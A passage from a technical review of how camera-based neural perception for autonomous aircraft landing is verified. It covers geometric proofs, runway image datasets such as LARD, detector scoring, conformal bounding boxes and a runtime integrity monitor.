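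The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, when the search looks for failures inside a proposed envelope. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops a method of this kind for general control systems. The method starts with a candidate set of safe starting states, maps the failures inside it, and bounds the error of the estimated failure probability for a finite number of samples. AutoLand's envelope would be a natural test case for this method. A directed search could run most of its simulations along the edge of the glare, where a small error in the envelope would be most likely to allow a bad landing, instead of spreading them over all the permitted lighting conditions as random sampling would.

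## Proofs from camera geometry and models of the image

Sampling and falsification treat the perception network as a black box. A proof about the network itself has to cover every image the camera could take during a landing, and nobody has a formula for that set of images.

Tools that verify neural networks need such a formula. Given a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, the tool tries to prove that every input leads to an acceptable output. For images, the usual input set contains every picture that differs from a given one by at most a small amount at each pixel. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that such sets represent camera motion poorly, because a slight change of angle can alter every pixel.

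Suppose dark ground has a pixel value of 0 and white paint has a value of 1. If the aircraft drifts far enough to shift the runway's edge by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1. An input set that allows a change of 1 at every pixel contains both views, but it also contains every other possible image. Even at 16 by 16 pixels, there are $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, possible black-and-white images, and almost none of them show a runway.

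Researchers have avoided this problem by including the camera's geometry in the proof, training a second network to imitate the camera, or proving a narrower result that covers only small changes to a single image.

### The camera as a network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) rewrote the pinhole formula as a neural network whose weights come from the camera's dimensions instead of training. They joined it to the front of a network that steers the aircraft from images. The joined network takes the aircraft's state and returns a steering command, so the verification tool can work with a set of states, which is easy to write down.

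Santa Cruz and Shoukry's tool works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. These networks can only compute piecewise linear functions, so they can't compute the division by distance exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, $(\zeta_1,\zeta_2)$ and $(\zeta_3,\zeta_4)$. The division happens in the conversion to these coordinates, outside the network.

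Drawing the image then takes only comparisons. A pixel is white if the runway edge crosses one of its four sides. For the side from $A$ to $B$, the signs of two numbers $O_1$ and $O_2$ show on which side of the line $AB$ each end of the runway edge lies. Two more, $O_3$ and $O_4$, show on which side of the runway edge $A$ and $B$ lie. The lines cross if both pairs have opposite signs, and $O_1$ and $O_2$ have opposite signs exactly when

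$$|O_1| + |O_2| - |O_1 + O_2| > 0.$$

A ReLU network can compute this because $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$. The drawing network needs 68 units per pixel for each runway edge. That is about 17,000 units per edge for the 16 by 16 images in the experiment, and over a million for the 128 by 128 crops in Daedalean's pipeline.

The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the states into small cells.
2. Compute the joined network's command at the centre of each cell, and suppose that the command elsewhere in the cell differs from it by at most $\mu$.
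3. Work out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and check that no sequence of moves breaks the safety requirement. Repeat with larger values of $\mu$ to find how much variation the landing tolerates.
4. Use the verification tool to prove that the command really does stay within that limit in each cell.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried this on a small network, with two layers of 128 units, that had learned to land by imitation. The simulated aircraft flew at 25 m/s, already pointing at the runway, and the network controlled only its pitch rate. There were 4,096 cells, and the limit on $\mu$ was 1.1 radians per second (about 63 degrees per second). The tool took 76 seconds per cell on average, so checking every cell would take about 86 hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give times for 100 random cells and for the first 500, and report that the network was safe.

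Such a large variation was tolerable because the safety requirement was weak. The aircraft only had to avoid an unsafe region defined as 800 m out and 200 m up with a pitch of 57 degrees, and the check covered 20 steps, or 2 seconds and 50 m of flight. The example landing starts 1,000 m out and 1,000 m up, far steeper than a 3 degree approach. The images contain only the two runway edges, with no noise or other objects. Still, unlike any contract, the method links the aircraft's position to its steering command through the image without sampling images.

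### Picking out the runway

In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) use the same camera model to remove everything but the runway from real images. For each cell of states, they compute which pixels the runway could light up from anywhere in that cell and blank out all the others. They then check whether the remaining pixels form lines at the angles and positions a runway would have when seen from that cell. The cell that matches gives a certified set of possible states.

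An ordinary trained network then estimates the state from the cleaned image. If its estimate is inside the certified set, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the centre of the set, so the network can improve the estimate but cannot move it outside the certified set. The error is at most $4L_h\delta$, where $\delta$ is the radius of a cell in image coordinates and $L_h$ is the largest change in state per unit of change in those coordinates. $L_h$ is a version of the metres-per-pixel sensitivity calculated earlier, so the same cell radius gives a much weaker guarantee far from the runway.

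The theorem assumes that nothing else in the picture looks like a runway and that no clutter touches the pixels near the real one. The first assumption seriously limits the theorem's use at airports with parallel runways, such as Heathrow.

In the experiment, Santa Cruz and Shoukry used a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long and an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and which shows edges well. They collected 1,320 images from 1.6 to 1.8 m away and 0.8 to 1 m up. Scaled to a runway 40 m wide, the camera would be about 340 m away at an angle of 28 degrees. They report the error for two images, 0.078 and 0.045, both within the bound. Preparing the filters for just 27 cells took about nine hours.

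### A certified error for a trained network

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the camera model to any flat target made of polygons, and to all six position and rotation variables. They call the result a geometric generative model. It draws the target as seen from any pose, and they use its drawings to train a pose network and then to bound the network's error. The guarantee has these conditions:

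- The target is flat, and its shape is known exactly.
- The whole target is in view.
- The image is binary, with every pixel either on or off.
- Noise flips no more than a fixed number of pixels.
- Poses that produce the same image are close together.

To obtain the bound, they test the network on a grid of poses and record its largest error $\varepsilon$. Every other pose is within some distance $\eta$ of a grid pose. Moving from the grid pose to the true one changes the image by at most $L_c\eta$, where $L_c$ is the camera model's sensitivity to movement. The estimate then changes by at most $L_n L_c\eta$, where $L_n$ is the network's sensitivity to changes in the image. The true pose has also changed by up to $\eta$, so the error is at most

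$$\varepsilon + \eta\,(L_c L_n + 1).$$

The full formula adds to $\eta$ the largest distance between two poses that produce identical images. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimated this distance as zero because no two grid poses gave the same image.

They certified one network for a road sign and another for a miniature set of runway markings, 30 by 10 cm, with threshold stripes and a runway number. The runway grid had 5.83 million poses. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the worst error, in straight-line distance, of a network that always outputs the middle of the range, whatever the image. It was calculated for this report from the published pose ranges.

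| | Road sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
| Median error | 6 cm, 1.7 degrees | 13 cm, 2.5 degrees |
| Largest error on the grid | 38 cm, 16 degrees | 196 cm, 24 degrees |
| Certified error | 43 cm, 22 degrees | 203 cm, 31 degrees |
| Largest error when always answering with the middle | 82 cm, 45 degrees | 164 cm, 20 degrees |

The certified error for the sign is roughly half the error of a blind guess. For the runway, it is larger than the error of a blind guess, even though the network is usually accurate to 13 cm, because a few poses with very large errors set the bound for all the others. Halving the grid spacing in all six dimensions would take 64 times as many poses, about 373 million, and lower the certified error by only about 3 cm.

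At least one of the constants that Santa Cruz and colleagues use for the sign, $L_c = 1$ and $L_n = 0.165$, must be too small. Together they imply that the estimate moves at most 0.165 mm for each millimetre the camera moves. Two camera positions a metre apart would then get estimates no more than 165 mm apart, so at least one estimate would be wrong by 418 mm or more. But the largest error on the grid was 375 mm, and the grid contains positions more than a metre apart. $L_c$ is more likely to be too small, because a binary pixel flips all at once, however little the camera moves, so no finite value can hold for very small movements.

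The certified errors are therefore probably too low. The tests could not have revealed this because Santa Cruz and colleagues drew their synthetic test poses from the grid, whereas the formula is needed for poses between the grid points. Testing a few hundred thousand of those would be an easy check.

They also compared their networks with standard geometric solvers, including several for perspective-n-point. On the runway markings, the best solver had a median error of 2.3 cm, compared with 13 cm for the network, but it returned no usable estimate for about a tenth of the poses, while the network returned an estimate for every pose. A landing system can easily detect a missing estimate and rely on inertial sensors until the next one, but an estimate that is wrong by nearly 2 m in a 4 m space may be harder to detect.

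### Certifying a set of poses

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use no trained network and return a set of poses instead of a single estimate. Before the flight, they divide the possible poses into boxes and compute, for each box, every pixel the target could light up. When an image arrives, they discard each box that is inconsistent with it, then shrink the remaining boxes using the positions of the target's corners. If the assumptions hold, the true pose must be in one of the boxes that remain.

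They simulated a landing aircraft with a 200 by 200 pixel camera at distances of 50 to 350 model units, and tested 100 random poses for each of three runway markings. The set of poses always contained the true pose. For the marking "30", the set filled 0.16% of the six-dimensional pose space on average.

That is less precise than it sounds, because a region that fills 0.16% of a six-dimensional box and is equally narrow in every direction is still 34% as wide as the box ($0.0016^{1/6} \approx 0.34$). The real sets may be much narrower in some directions and wider in others, and they were tighter close to the runway. Computing one took 2.8 seconds on a laptop processor, during which an airliner at 70 m/s would fly nearly 200 m. Ladner and colleagues expect faster code and graphics processors to reduce this time.

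On 138 real images of a road sign, the set again contained the true pose every time. It filled 5.5% of the pose space when computed from raw images and 1.2% after basic noise removal. The proof allowed noise to change up to 1% of the pixels, a limit that Ladner and colleagues set by experiment. The proof also assumed that noise never switches off a pixel along the target's edges, although fog or worn paint could easily do so.

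### Learned models of the image

A generative network can learn to represent grass, buildings and changing light, which polygons cannot. In 2022, Katz and colleagues replaced the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN), as described in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). This network produces an image from the aircraft's state and some random numbers, after training against a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Joining it to the controller gives a single network from state to command, as in NNLander-VeriF, but with a learned camera model.

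The random numbers vary the images but have no physical meaning. Nobody can say which values correspond to dusk or a wet runway, so the verifier has to allow for a whole range of them. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that this forces the verifier to consider many images that the real camera would never take. On a simulated emergency-braking task for a car, with a GAN in place of the camera, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the states undecided.

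Geng and colleagues removed the random numbers, so their model produces one image for each state. They also trained it to produce images that make the controller give the same command as the real ones, which matters more than matching every pixel of the background. On a braking car and three standard control problems, the safety bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with GANs. But a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in light, which can matter a great deal, as AutoLand's failures in glare show.

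Akinwande and colleagues restore the variation with inputs that represent physical quantities, such as lighting. They train the model on simulated images with known values of these quantities, and the verifier then covers a stated range of each. For both taxiing and braking, their model reproduced unseen images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. They ran the proofs only on the braking task. In its colour version, which nobody had verified before, they either proved safety or found a failure for over 80% of the states.

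These proofs are about a system in which the learned model has replaced the camera. Akinwande and colleagues say that the guarantee carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. For example, if a real image and its generated counterpart never lead to commands more than $d$ apart, and the calculation allows for an extra error of $d$ in every command, the proof covers the real aircraft too.

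Engineers can only estimate $d$ from sample images, even though it is a worst case over all states and conditions. Training makes the average difference small, but the difference could still be large in a narrow range of sun angles. This is the same sampling problem as with perception contracts, except that the errors are in generated images rather than estimated positions. Still, the verifier checks a whole range of lighting at once, and can do so for a new controller without new flights.

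### How far the keypoints can move

Keypoint verification addresses the narrower question of how far the network's keypoints can move if one particular image changes a little. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check all the keypoints together, whereas earlier work checked each one separately.

Their method applies to networks that produce one heatmap per keypoint, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the keypoint's position. The input set consists of an original image, several altered versions of it, and every weighted mixture of these. If one version has a dark patch, for example, the set also includes every fainter version of that patch. The allowed errors satisfy

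$$P\,\delta v \le b,$$

where $\delta v$ lists the horizontal and vertical errors of all the keypoints, and each row of $P$ and $b$ sets a limit on some combination of them.

Separate limits on each keypoint are wasteful because some combinations of errors matter far more than others. Take the two near corners of a 45 m runway seen from 2,300 m. By the earlier arithmetic, an error of one pixel in the width between them moves the estimated position about fifty times as far as shifting both corners one pixel the same way. Suppose the landing can tolerate a width error of 2 pixels and a shift of up to 5 pixels in either corner. With horizontal errors $a$ and $b$, the joint requirement is

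$$|a - b| \le 2, \qquad |a| \le 5, \qquad |b| \le 5.$$

Equal separate limits guarantee the same width only if they keep each corner within 1 pixel. A network that moves both corners 3 pixels to the left exceeds those limits, although its estimate is good enough to land with. On a plot of $a$ against $b$, the joint limits allow an area of 36 square pixels, compared with 4 for the separate limits.

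Treating the keypoints together also helps the calculation. A shadow affects all the heatmaps at once, so the conditions that push one corner furthest left may not be the ones that push another furthest right. Luo and Liu compute a set that contains every combination of heatmaps the network could produce, and they keep track of the links between heatmaps. An optimization program then searches the set for a combination whose peaks break the joint limit. If none exists, the network is proven robust for those images. Finding one is inconclusive, because the set may include heatmaps that the network never produces. Luo and Liu report that the joint check still works under strict error limits at which separate checks fail.

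When keypoint errors are small, the pose that PnP returns changes almost in proportion to them. An engineer could therefore express the pose error allowed during landing as rows of $P$, which would connect this kind of proof to a perception contract.

But each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Blending the views from two camera positions produces a double exposure rather than the view from halfway between them, so the method doesn't cover the aircraft's movement. Luo and Liu's example is also an image of a parked aeroplane rather than of a runway seen from an aircraft.

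### The dispute with perception contracts

Santa Cruz and colleagues dismiss the guarantees of perception contracts as "probabilistic and non-compositional". Researchers who use contracts object that geometric proofs need an expert to build a new model for each application and leave out light and weather. They also object that real perception pipelines are too large for verification tools.

Contracts are indeed probabilistic, because LearnContract guarantees only a percentage of samples. A geometric bound covers every pose in its range, including untested ones. However, it holds only for images that meet its conditions, and the evidence that real images meet them is also statistical. Ladner and colleagues had 138 successes out of 138, but even if the images were independent, a failure rate of up to 2.1% would still be plausible at 95% confidence. Santa Cruz and colleagues also relied on a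 sample of poses to decide that no two poses look alike.

The term "non-compositional" is only partly accurate. Guarantees about the parts of a system compose if they combine into a guarantee about the whole, as they do in the safety theorem for contracts when every estimate conforms. A guarantee that covers only a percentage of frames does not compose. A worst-case error bound avoids this problem because it holds in every frame. A certified pose error is itself a perception contract in which $M(x)$ is a ball around the true pose and every estimate conforms for images that meet the conditions. The two methods could therefore work together if the ball were small enough for the controller, but a ball wider than the space of possible positions is too large.

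The objection about expert modelling is weaker for runways than for most other scenes because runway markings follow published standards. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a new target in a file listing the corners of its polygons. Geng and colleagues, who favour learned models, agree that geometric methods work well for runways and struggle in less structured scenes. The polygons still have to match the real paint, and even basic dimensions can be wrong, as the runway width was in Daedalean's database.

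The contract side is clearly right about light and weather. Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude any overall change in lighting from their noise limit, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that weather may hide the target. Before the certified network receives a real image of the road sign, ordinary software averages ten camera frames of a tenth of a second each and uses a threshold to decide which pixels are on. Glare would cause errors in that step, which the proof does not cover. DaRePC ran the whole pipeline in different light and so found AutoLand's glare problem, which a proof about polygons would have missed.

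The evidence on image size has changed since 2022. NNLander-VeriF needed over a minute per cell for tiny images, which supports the objection. Santa Cruz and colleagues handle the 2026 pose networks, which take images of 640 by 480 pixels, but they replace the verification tool with a grid of tests and two sensitivity constants, and the constants are the doubtful part. Ladner and colleagues handle images of the same size without such constants, but their method contains no learned network. None of these proofs covers a whole learned pipeline like AutoLand's.

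## Tests on runway image collections

Engineers test the trained network itself by running it on thousands of images labelled with the correct answers and counting its mistakes. These images cover far more runways than any of the simulated landings described so far, and they include the grass, buildings and shadows that polygon models leave out.

These tests are open-loop: the network's answer to one picture has no effect on the next, so they cannot reproduce failures like the oscillations in the Michigan study. Collections of separate pictures also don't show whether an error lasts for one frame or fourteen, which changes its effect on AutoLand's sideways path about ninefold. The tests are much better at showing how performance varies across airports, distances, image types and weather.

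### The LARD collections

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) knew of no public collection of runway images taken from the front of an approaching aircraft, so they made one, *LARD*, with Google Earth. Someone marks each runway's four corners once on a map, and the pinhole camera formula then gives their positions in every picture. The training set has 14,433 pictures of 32 runways, and the synthetic test set has 2,221 pictures of 79 other runways.

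LARD 2.0, published in 2026, is much larger. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite imagery. They chose 30 camera poses for each of about 980 runways and rendered every pose with five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. They kept about 110,000 of the roughly 147,000 possible pictures. Some of the discarded pictures had the camera inside a hillside, and others showed runways with badly degraded markings. Removing pictures with degraded markings was meant to exclude rendering faults, but it may also have excluded some runways whose paint really is worn.

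Half of the airports are for training and half for testing. Splitting the pictures at random would make the test results misleading, because the network would be tested on runways it had trained on, and pictures of the same runway are very alike.

The operational design domain (ODD) runs from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold. The aircraft may be up to 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, and its vertical path angle may range from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, measured from a point 305 m beyond the threshold. Pitch may range from 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up. The limits on yaw (heading relative to the runway) and roll tighten as the aircraft approaches the runway.

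| Distance to threshold | Yaw, either way | Roll, either way | Sideways limit at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | 24 degrees | 30 degrees | 314 m |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | 24 degrees | 15 degrees | 236 m |
| 2,500 to 280 m | 18.5 degrees | 10 degrees | 131 m |

At 280 m the sideways limit is only 15 m, but this domain is still much wider than AutoLand's starting box, where the heading was within 0.06 degrees of the runway's. Bougacha and colleagues draw each value uniformly from its range, so steep banks are as common as level flight. An average score on these pictures therefore measures performance across the whole domain rather than on a typical landing.

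Images in a dataset can fall outside its declared domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only 64% of 12,212 training images from the first version of LARD were within the dataset's own limits on position and attitude. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, use LARD to show how engineers can turn a domain defined for the aircraft into properties they can check in each image.

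### Runways near the border

Some runways are visible in an image even though the aircraft is slightly outside their approach cone. Bougacha and colleagues label a runway "Extended ODD" if at least one value is outside its normal range but all are within twice the limits.

They needed this band partly because runway positions differ between the five sources, often by a few metres. Moving a runway 3 m sideways changes the aircraft's angle from the centreline by only 0.03 degrees at 6,000 m, but by 0.6 degrees at 280 m, which is a fifth of the permitted range on that side. The same pose can therefore be inside the domain in one source's picture and outside it in another's.

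Rotations cause a similar problem because they affect each other. If an aircraft banked at 30 degrees lowers its nose by 15 degrees about its wing axis, the nose also swings nearly 8 degrees to the side. As a result, a pose generated with a permitted yaw can end up outside the yaw limit.

Parallel runways make the border matter even more. If two runways are 200 m apart and an aircraft is lined up with one of them, at 6,000 m it is only 1.9 degrees off the other's centreline, so both runways are inside the domain and the detector should find both. As the aircraft approaches, the second runway moves into the extended band at about 3,800 m and out of it at about 1,900 m. The detector has no information about which runway the controllers have assigned, so another part of the aircraft has to choose between the boxes.

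### Scoring a detector

The benchmark tests only the first stage of the pipeline, which draws a box around the runway. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as correct if its IoU is above a threshold, often 0.5.

The same pixel error lowers IoU more for distant runways. At 6,000 m, a runway 45 m wide is 6.7 pixels wide in these images, and a box one pixel too far left has an IoU of 5.7/7.7, or 0.74. At 280 m, the same one-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.99.

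Average precision combines the boxes from all the test pictures into one score. Precision is the share of the boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the runways the detector has found. The program ranks the boxes from most to least confident, goes down the list, and averages the precision over all levels of recall. For example, if there are two runways and three boxes, and only the second-ranked box is wrong, precision is 1 when the detector has found the first runway and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average is 0.83. If the wrong box were ranked last, the score would be 1.

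Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision for each kind of object, but here there is only one kind. Researchers often also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives a stricter score.

Low-ranked mistakes lower the score very little, so a detector can score high while producing many false boxes. A detector from the widely used YOLO family, trained only on runways inside the domain, scored 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but produced 80,002 boxes, at least 18,000 more than the number of runways in the domain and the extended band together. A landing system would have to set a confidence threshold that removes the false boxes without losing too many real runways.

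The extended score, e-mAP, treats runways in the extended band as optional targets. After the detector has run, e-mAP counts whichever of these runways give the detector its best result. The table, which uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, shows why this matters.

| Runways used in training | mAP, domain only | mAP, domain and extended band | e-mAP | Extended-band runways found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.965 | 57% |
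| Domain and extended band | 0.870 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 95% |

The detector with more training examples gets a much worse ordinary score on the domain, mostly because that score counts its boxes around extended-band runways as mistakes. Under e-mAP, the two detectors are almost equal. But e-mAP is too lenient for an aircraft approaching parallel runways, since it does not penalise a box around the neighbouring runway even if the aircraft might follow that box.

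### Training on one source or several

Bougacha and colleagues then trained eleven detectors with the same design: five on a single image source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. They tested each detector on pictures from every source.

The detector trained on all five image sources had the best average score, and leaving out any source lowered that score. The detector trained only on X-Plane was clearly the worst, doing well on X-Plane's own pictures of unfamiliar airports but poorly on every other source. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain, and detectors trained on one worked reasonably well on the other but less well on Google Earth and Flight Simulator. Google Earth, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite photographs, was the best single source.

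All five sources show the same airports from the same poses, so the poor results of the detector trained on X-Plane images when tested on the other sources must come mostly from differences in textures, lighting and other details of rendering. The failure maps and tolerances that other researchers measured in X-Plane may therefore not carry over to real runways, even where the geometry is realistic.

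The advantage of using all five sources is harder to interpret, because that detector also had roughly five times as many training pictures as the single-source ones. Training on equal numbers of pictures would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In one exception to the general pattern, the detector trained without Google Earth did better on Flight Simulator's pictures than the one trained on all five sources.

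### Real landings

A real camera is in effect a sixth source of images. The first LARD included 103 hand-labelled frames from landing videos, and later versions have about 1,800. In *YOLO-RWY*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained a modified YOLO detector only on LARD's synthetic images and tested it on these frames. Its average precision over the ten IoU thresholds was 0.760 on synthetic images of new runways, 0.611 on ordinary real footage, and 0.413 on difficult footage with rain, snow, fog, backlight or low light.

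Part of the first drop comes from image size. The detector had shrunk every picture to 640 pixels, which removes a lot of detail from a distant runway. Testing the same network at 1,280 pixels raised its score on ordinary footage to 0.744, close to the 0.785 it now achieved on synthetic pictures. The score on difficult footage also rose, to 0.517, but the gap from ordinary footage did not shrink, so the larger images did not make up for bad weather.

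Also training the network at 1,280 pixels raised its score on synthetic images to 0.848 but lowered its score on difficult footage to 0.489. The network probably learned more from the extra detail about how Google Earth images look, just as the X-Plane detector learned how X-Plane images look.

The landing videos don't record the aircraft's position, so researchers can measure errors in the box but not in the pose. The videos do show the time left before landing, so the table gives the detector's scores by that time, with the corresponding distances for an airliner flying at 70 m/s.

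| Time to landing | Approximate distance | Ordinary footage | Difficult footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 s | under 0.7 km | 0.884 | 0.689 |
| 10 to 20 s | 0.7 to 1.4 km | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| 20 to 40 s | 1.4 to 2.8 km | 0.657 | 0.378 |
| 40 to 80 s | 2.8 to 5.6 km | 0.496 | 0.252 |
| 80 to 160 s | 5.6 to 11.2 km | 0.343 | 0.020 |

These scores probably come from the larger image size. In ordinary footage they are at least 7% above the unmodified detector's in every row, but at 640 pixels the overall improvement was only 4%. Failure in the last row isn't surprising, because the aircraft is farther away than in any training picture. The 40 to 80 second row is more worrying, because an automatic approach would already depend on the camera by then and bad conditions halve the score.

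After Li, Xia and colleagues trained the detector further on the ordinary real footage, its score on the difficult footage rose from 0.413 to about 0.58, although none of the added footage was from the difficult set. Some airports appear in more than one part of LARD, so part of this gain may come from runways the detector had already seen in training.

### Fog, glare and darkness

LARD 2.0 divides the aircraft's position and attitude into precise ranges, but it covers only good weather. Bougacha and colleagues kept this restriction because some of their sources can't show night or bad weather. The benchmark therefore holds the light almost constant, although AutoLand's safe envelope depended heavily on it. The two kinds of test complement each other because LARD 2.0 varies the runway in good light, while the main AutoLand study varied the light in one simulated setting.

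Dario and colleagues tested the effect of image quality by altering 2,212 synthetic LARD pictures. They counted an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that fell short of a fairly strict IoU threshold of 0.7. The detector made errors on 20% of even the unaltered pictures.

| Alteration | Errors, mild | Errors, medium | Errors, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 39% | 41% |
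| Extra brightness | 28% | 45% | 60% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 25% | 42% | 62% |
| Noise | 32% | 60% | 82% |

The large effect of brightness agrees with AutoLand's trouble with glare. The small effect of fog is weak evidence of safety in real fog, because the artificial fog is an overlay that doesn't thicken with distance. Real fog with 4 km visibility would completely hide a runway 6 km away. The severity levels are also arbitrary, so the table cannot show that noise is more dangerous than fog in flight.

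Bougacha and colleagues plan to use the two flight simulators to make new sets of pictures with clouds, night scenes and different seasons. Each of their scenarios already records a date and time, from which one could calculate the sun's angle. Varying that angle together with the brightness, as the Illinois team did, would show whether the irregular envelope found for AutoLand also appears at hundreds of other runways.

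### Boxes that contain the whole runway

Because the corner network sees only what is inside the box, a box that cuts off one corner can have a high IoU and still ruin the pose estimate. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, enlarge the boxes so that they contain the whole runway at a chosen rate. They use conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues applied to errors over whole runs, on the four sides of a box:

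1. Run the detector on held-out pictures and match its boxes to $n$ runways.
2. For each side $j$ of the box, measure $r_k(j)$, the number of pixels by which runway $k$ sticks out. The number is negative if there is room to spare.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, and let $\hat q(j)$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha/4)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of the values $r_1(j), \dots, r_n(j)$.
4. Move side $j$ of every new box outwards by $\hat q(j)$.

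Each side then fails with probability at most $\alpha/4$, so the chance that any of the four fails is at most $\alpha$:

$$\Pr(\text{runway} \subseteq \text{enlarged box}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

For example, with 39 held-out runways and a miss rate of 30%, or 7.5% for each of the box's four sides, the left margin is the 37th smallest error, because $(1-0.075) \times 40 = 37$. This is also the third largest error, so if the three largest are 9, 7 and 6 pixels, every new box grows by 6 pixels on the left. A new runway's error is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks and exceeds the margin only if it ranks in the top three, so the failure rate on the left is 3/40, or 7.5%. A 99% guarantee would need at least 399 held-out runways, and with 399 the margin on each side would be the largest error on that side.

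Zouzou and colleagues tested two YOLO detectors on LARD, with a target of containing the whole runway in 70% of cases. They enlarged the predicted boxes by either a fixed number of pixels or a margin proportional to the size of the box. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. These rates exceed the target because adding up the four failure rates counts some failures twice. The sides of the boxes grew by only 11% to 16% on average.

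Before their boxes were enlarged, the two detectors had average precisions of 96.9% and 98.1%. Both fell to about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway to count as correct. After enlargement, this stricter score was 53% to 57%. The score understates the share of boxes that contain the whole runway, because a box that cuts off the runway counts both as a false box and as a missed runway. If a share $p$ of the boxes passes, precision and recall are both about $p$ and the score is roughly $p^2$. A coverage of 77% therefore gives a score of 59%, close to the reported 57%. Similarly, a score of 1% implies that about one in ten of the original boxes contained the whole runway.

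Seventy percent is far too low for a landing, since the box could miss part of the runway in three pictures out of ten. Daedalean's pipeline avoids most of this problem by making its boxes three times as wide and high. This lowers the resolution, because the runway then fills only about 43 of the crop's 128 pixels in each direction. Conformal prediction could show how much of that enlargement is necessary.

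The guarantee also assumes that the new picture and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. New weather, a new camera or a new kind of airport breaks this assumption. If 12 of the 39 errors in the example were above 3 pixels and glare doubled every error, about 31% of the runways would extend past the 6-pixel margin on the left, instead of 7.5%, and the calculation would not reveal the change. Valentin and colleagues similarly expect a network's estimates of its own uncertainty to be reliable only on data where the network generalizes well.

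Even in familiar conditions, the calculation covers only runways that the detector has found. If fog or glare hides the runway completely, the detector produces no box for the calculation to enlarge.

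## Checks made during the approach

A safe envelope helps in flight only if the aircraft's systems can establish that the aircraft is inside it. Lighting is easy to check. A computer can calculate the sun's angle to the runway from the date, the time and an airport map, and the camera's exposure gives a rough measure of the light. Position is harder to check because the estimate comes from the camera and network, and the envelope is valid only if their errors stay within assumed limits. The true pose is unknown in flight, so a runtime monitor has to check the estimate against indirect evidence.

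### Comparing the corners with the runway's shape

Satellite receivers have a similar problem. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its three position coordinates and its clock error. If it has more than four, the extra measurements should agree with the rest, and a large disagreement reveals a fault. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In 2025, Valentin and colleagues, working with Airbus's Silicon Valley unit, adapted it to runway corners:

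1. For each corner $k$, the network gives a position $(u_k, v_k)$ and two standard deviations, $\sigma_{u,k}$ and $\sigma_{v,k}$, which estimate the likely error in each coordinate.
2. The PnP solver finds the best-fitting pose, giving less weight to uncertain corners.
3. The projection formula gives the positions $(\hat u_k, \hat v_k)$ at which the corners would appear from that pose.
4. The software adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by its variance:

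$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left[ \frac{(u_k-\hat u_k)^2}{\sigma_{u,k}^2} + \frac{(v_k-\hat v_k)^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2} \right].$$

5. If $s$ is above a threshold $T$, the software rejects the estimate.

Eight measurements minus six unknowns leave two degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

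$$\Pr(s > T) = e^{-T/2}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore gives $T = 2\ln 1000$, or about 13.8. (The published pseudocode has the final comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 images is high for a camera. At 30 images a second, a 150-second approach has 4,500 images and would average 4.5 false alarms. If the images were independent, only about 1% of approaches would have none. Keeping 99% of approaches free of false alarms would require a rate of 1 in 450,000 images, which raises the threshold to 26. Because $s$ grows with the square of the mismatch, the mismatch needed to trigger an alarm grows by only 37%.

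Real false alarms would tend to come in runs, like misses from a perception contract. Fewer approaches would have a false alarm than if images were independent, but those that did might have many in a row. Waiting for a second or third alarm before acting would therefore help less than the calculation for independent images suggests.

### Whether the uncertainties are right

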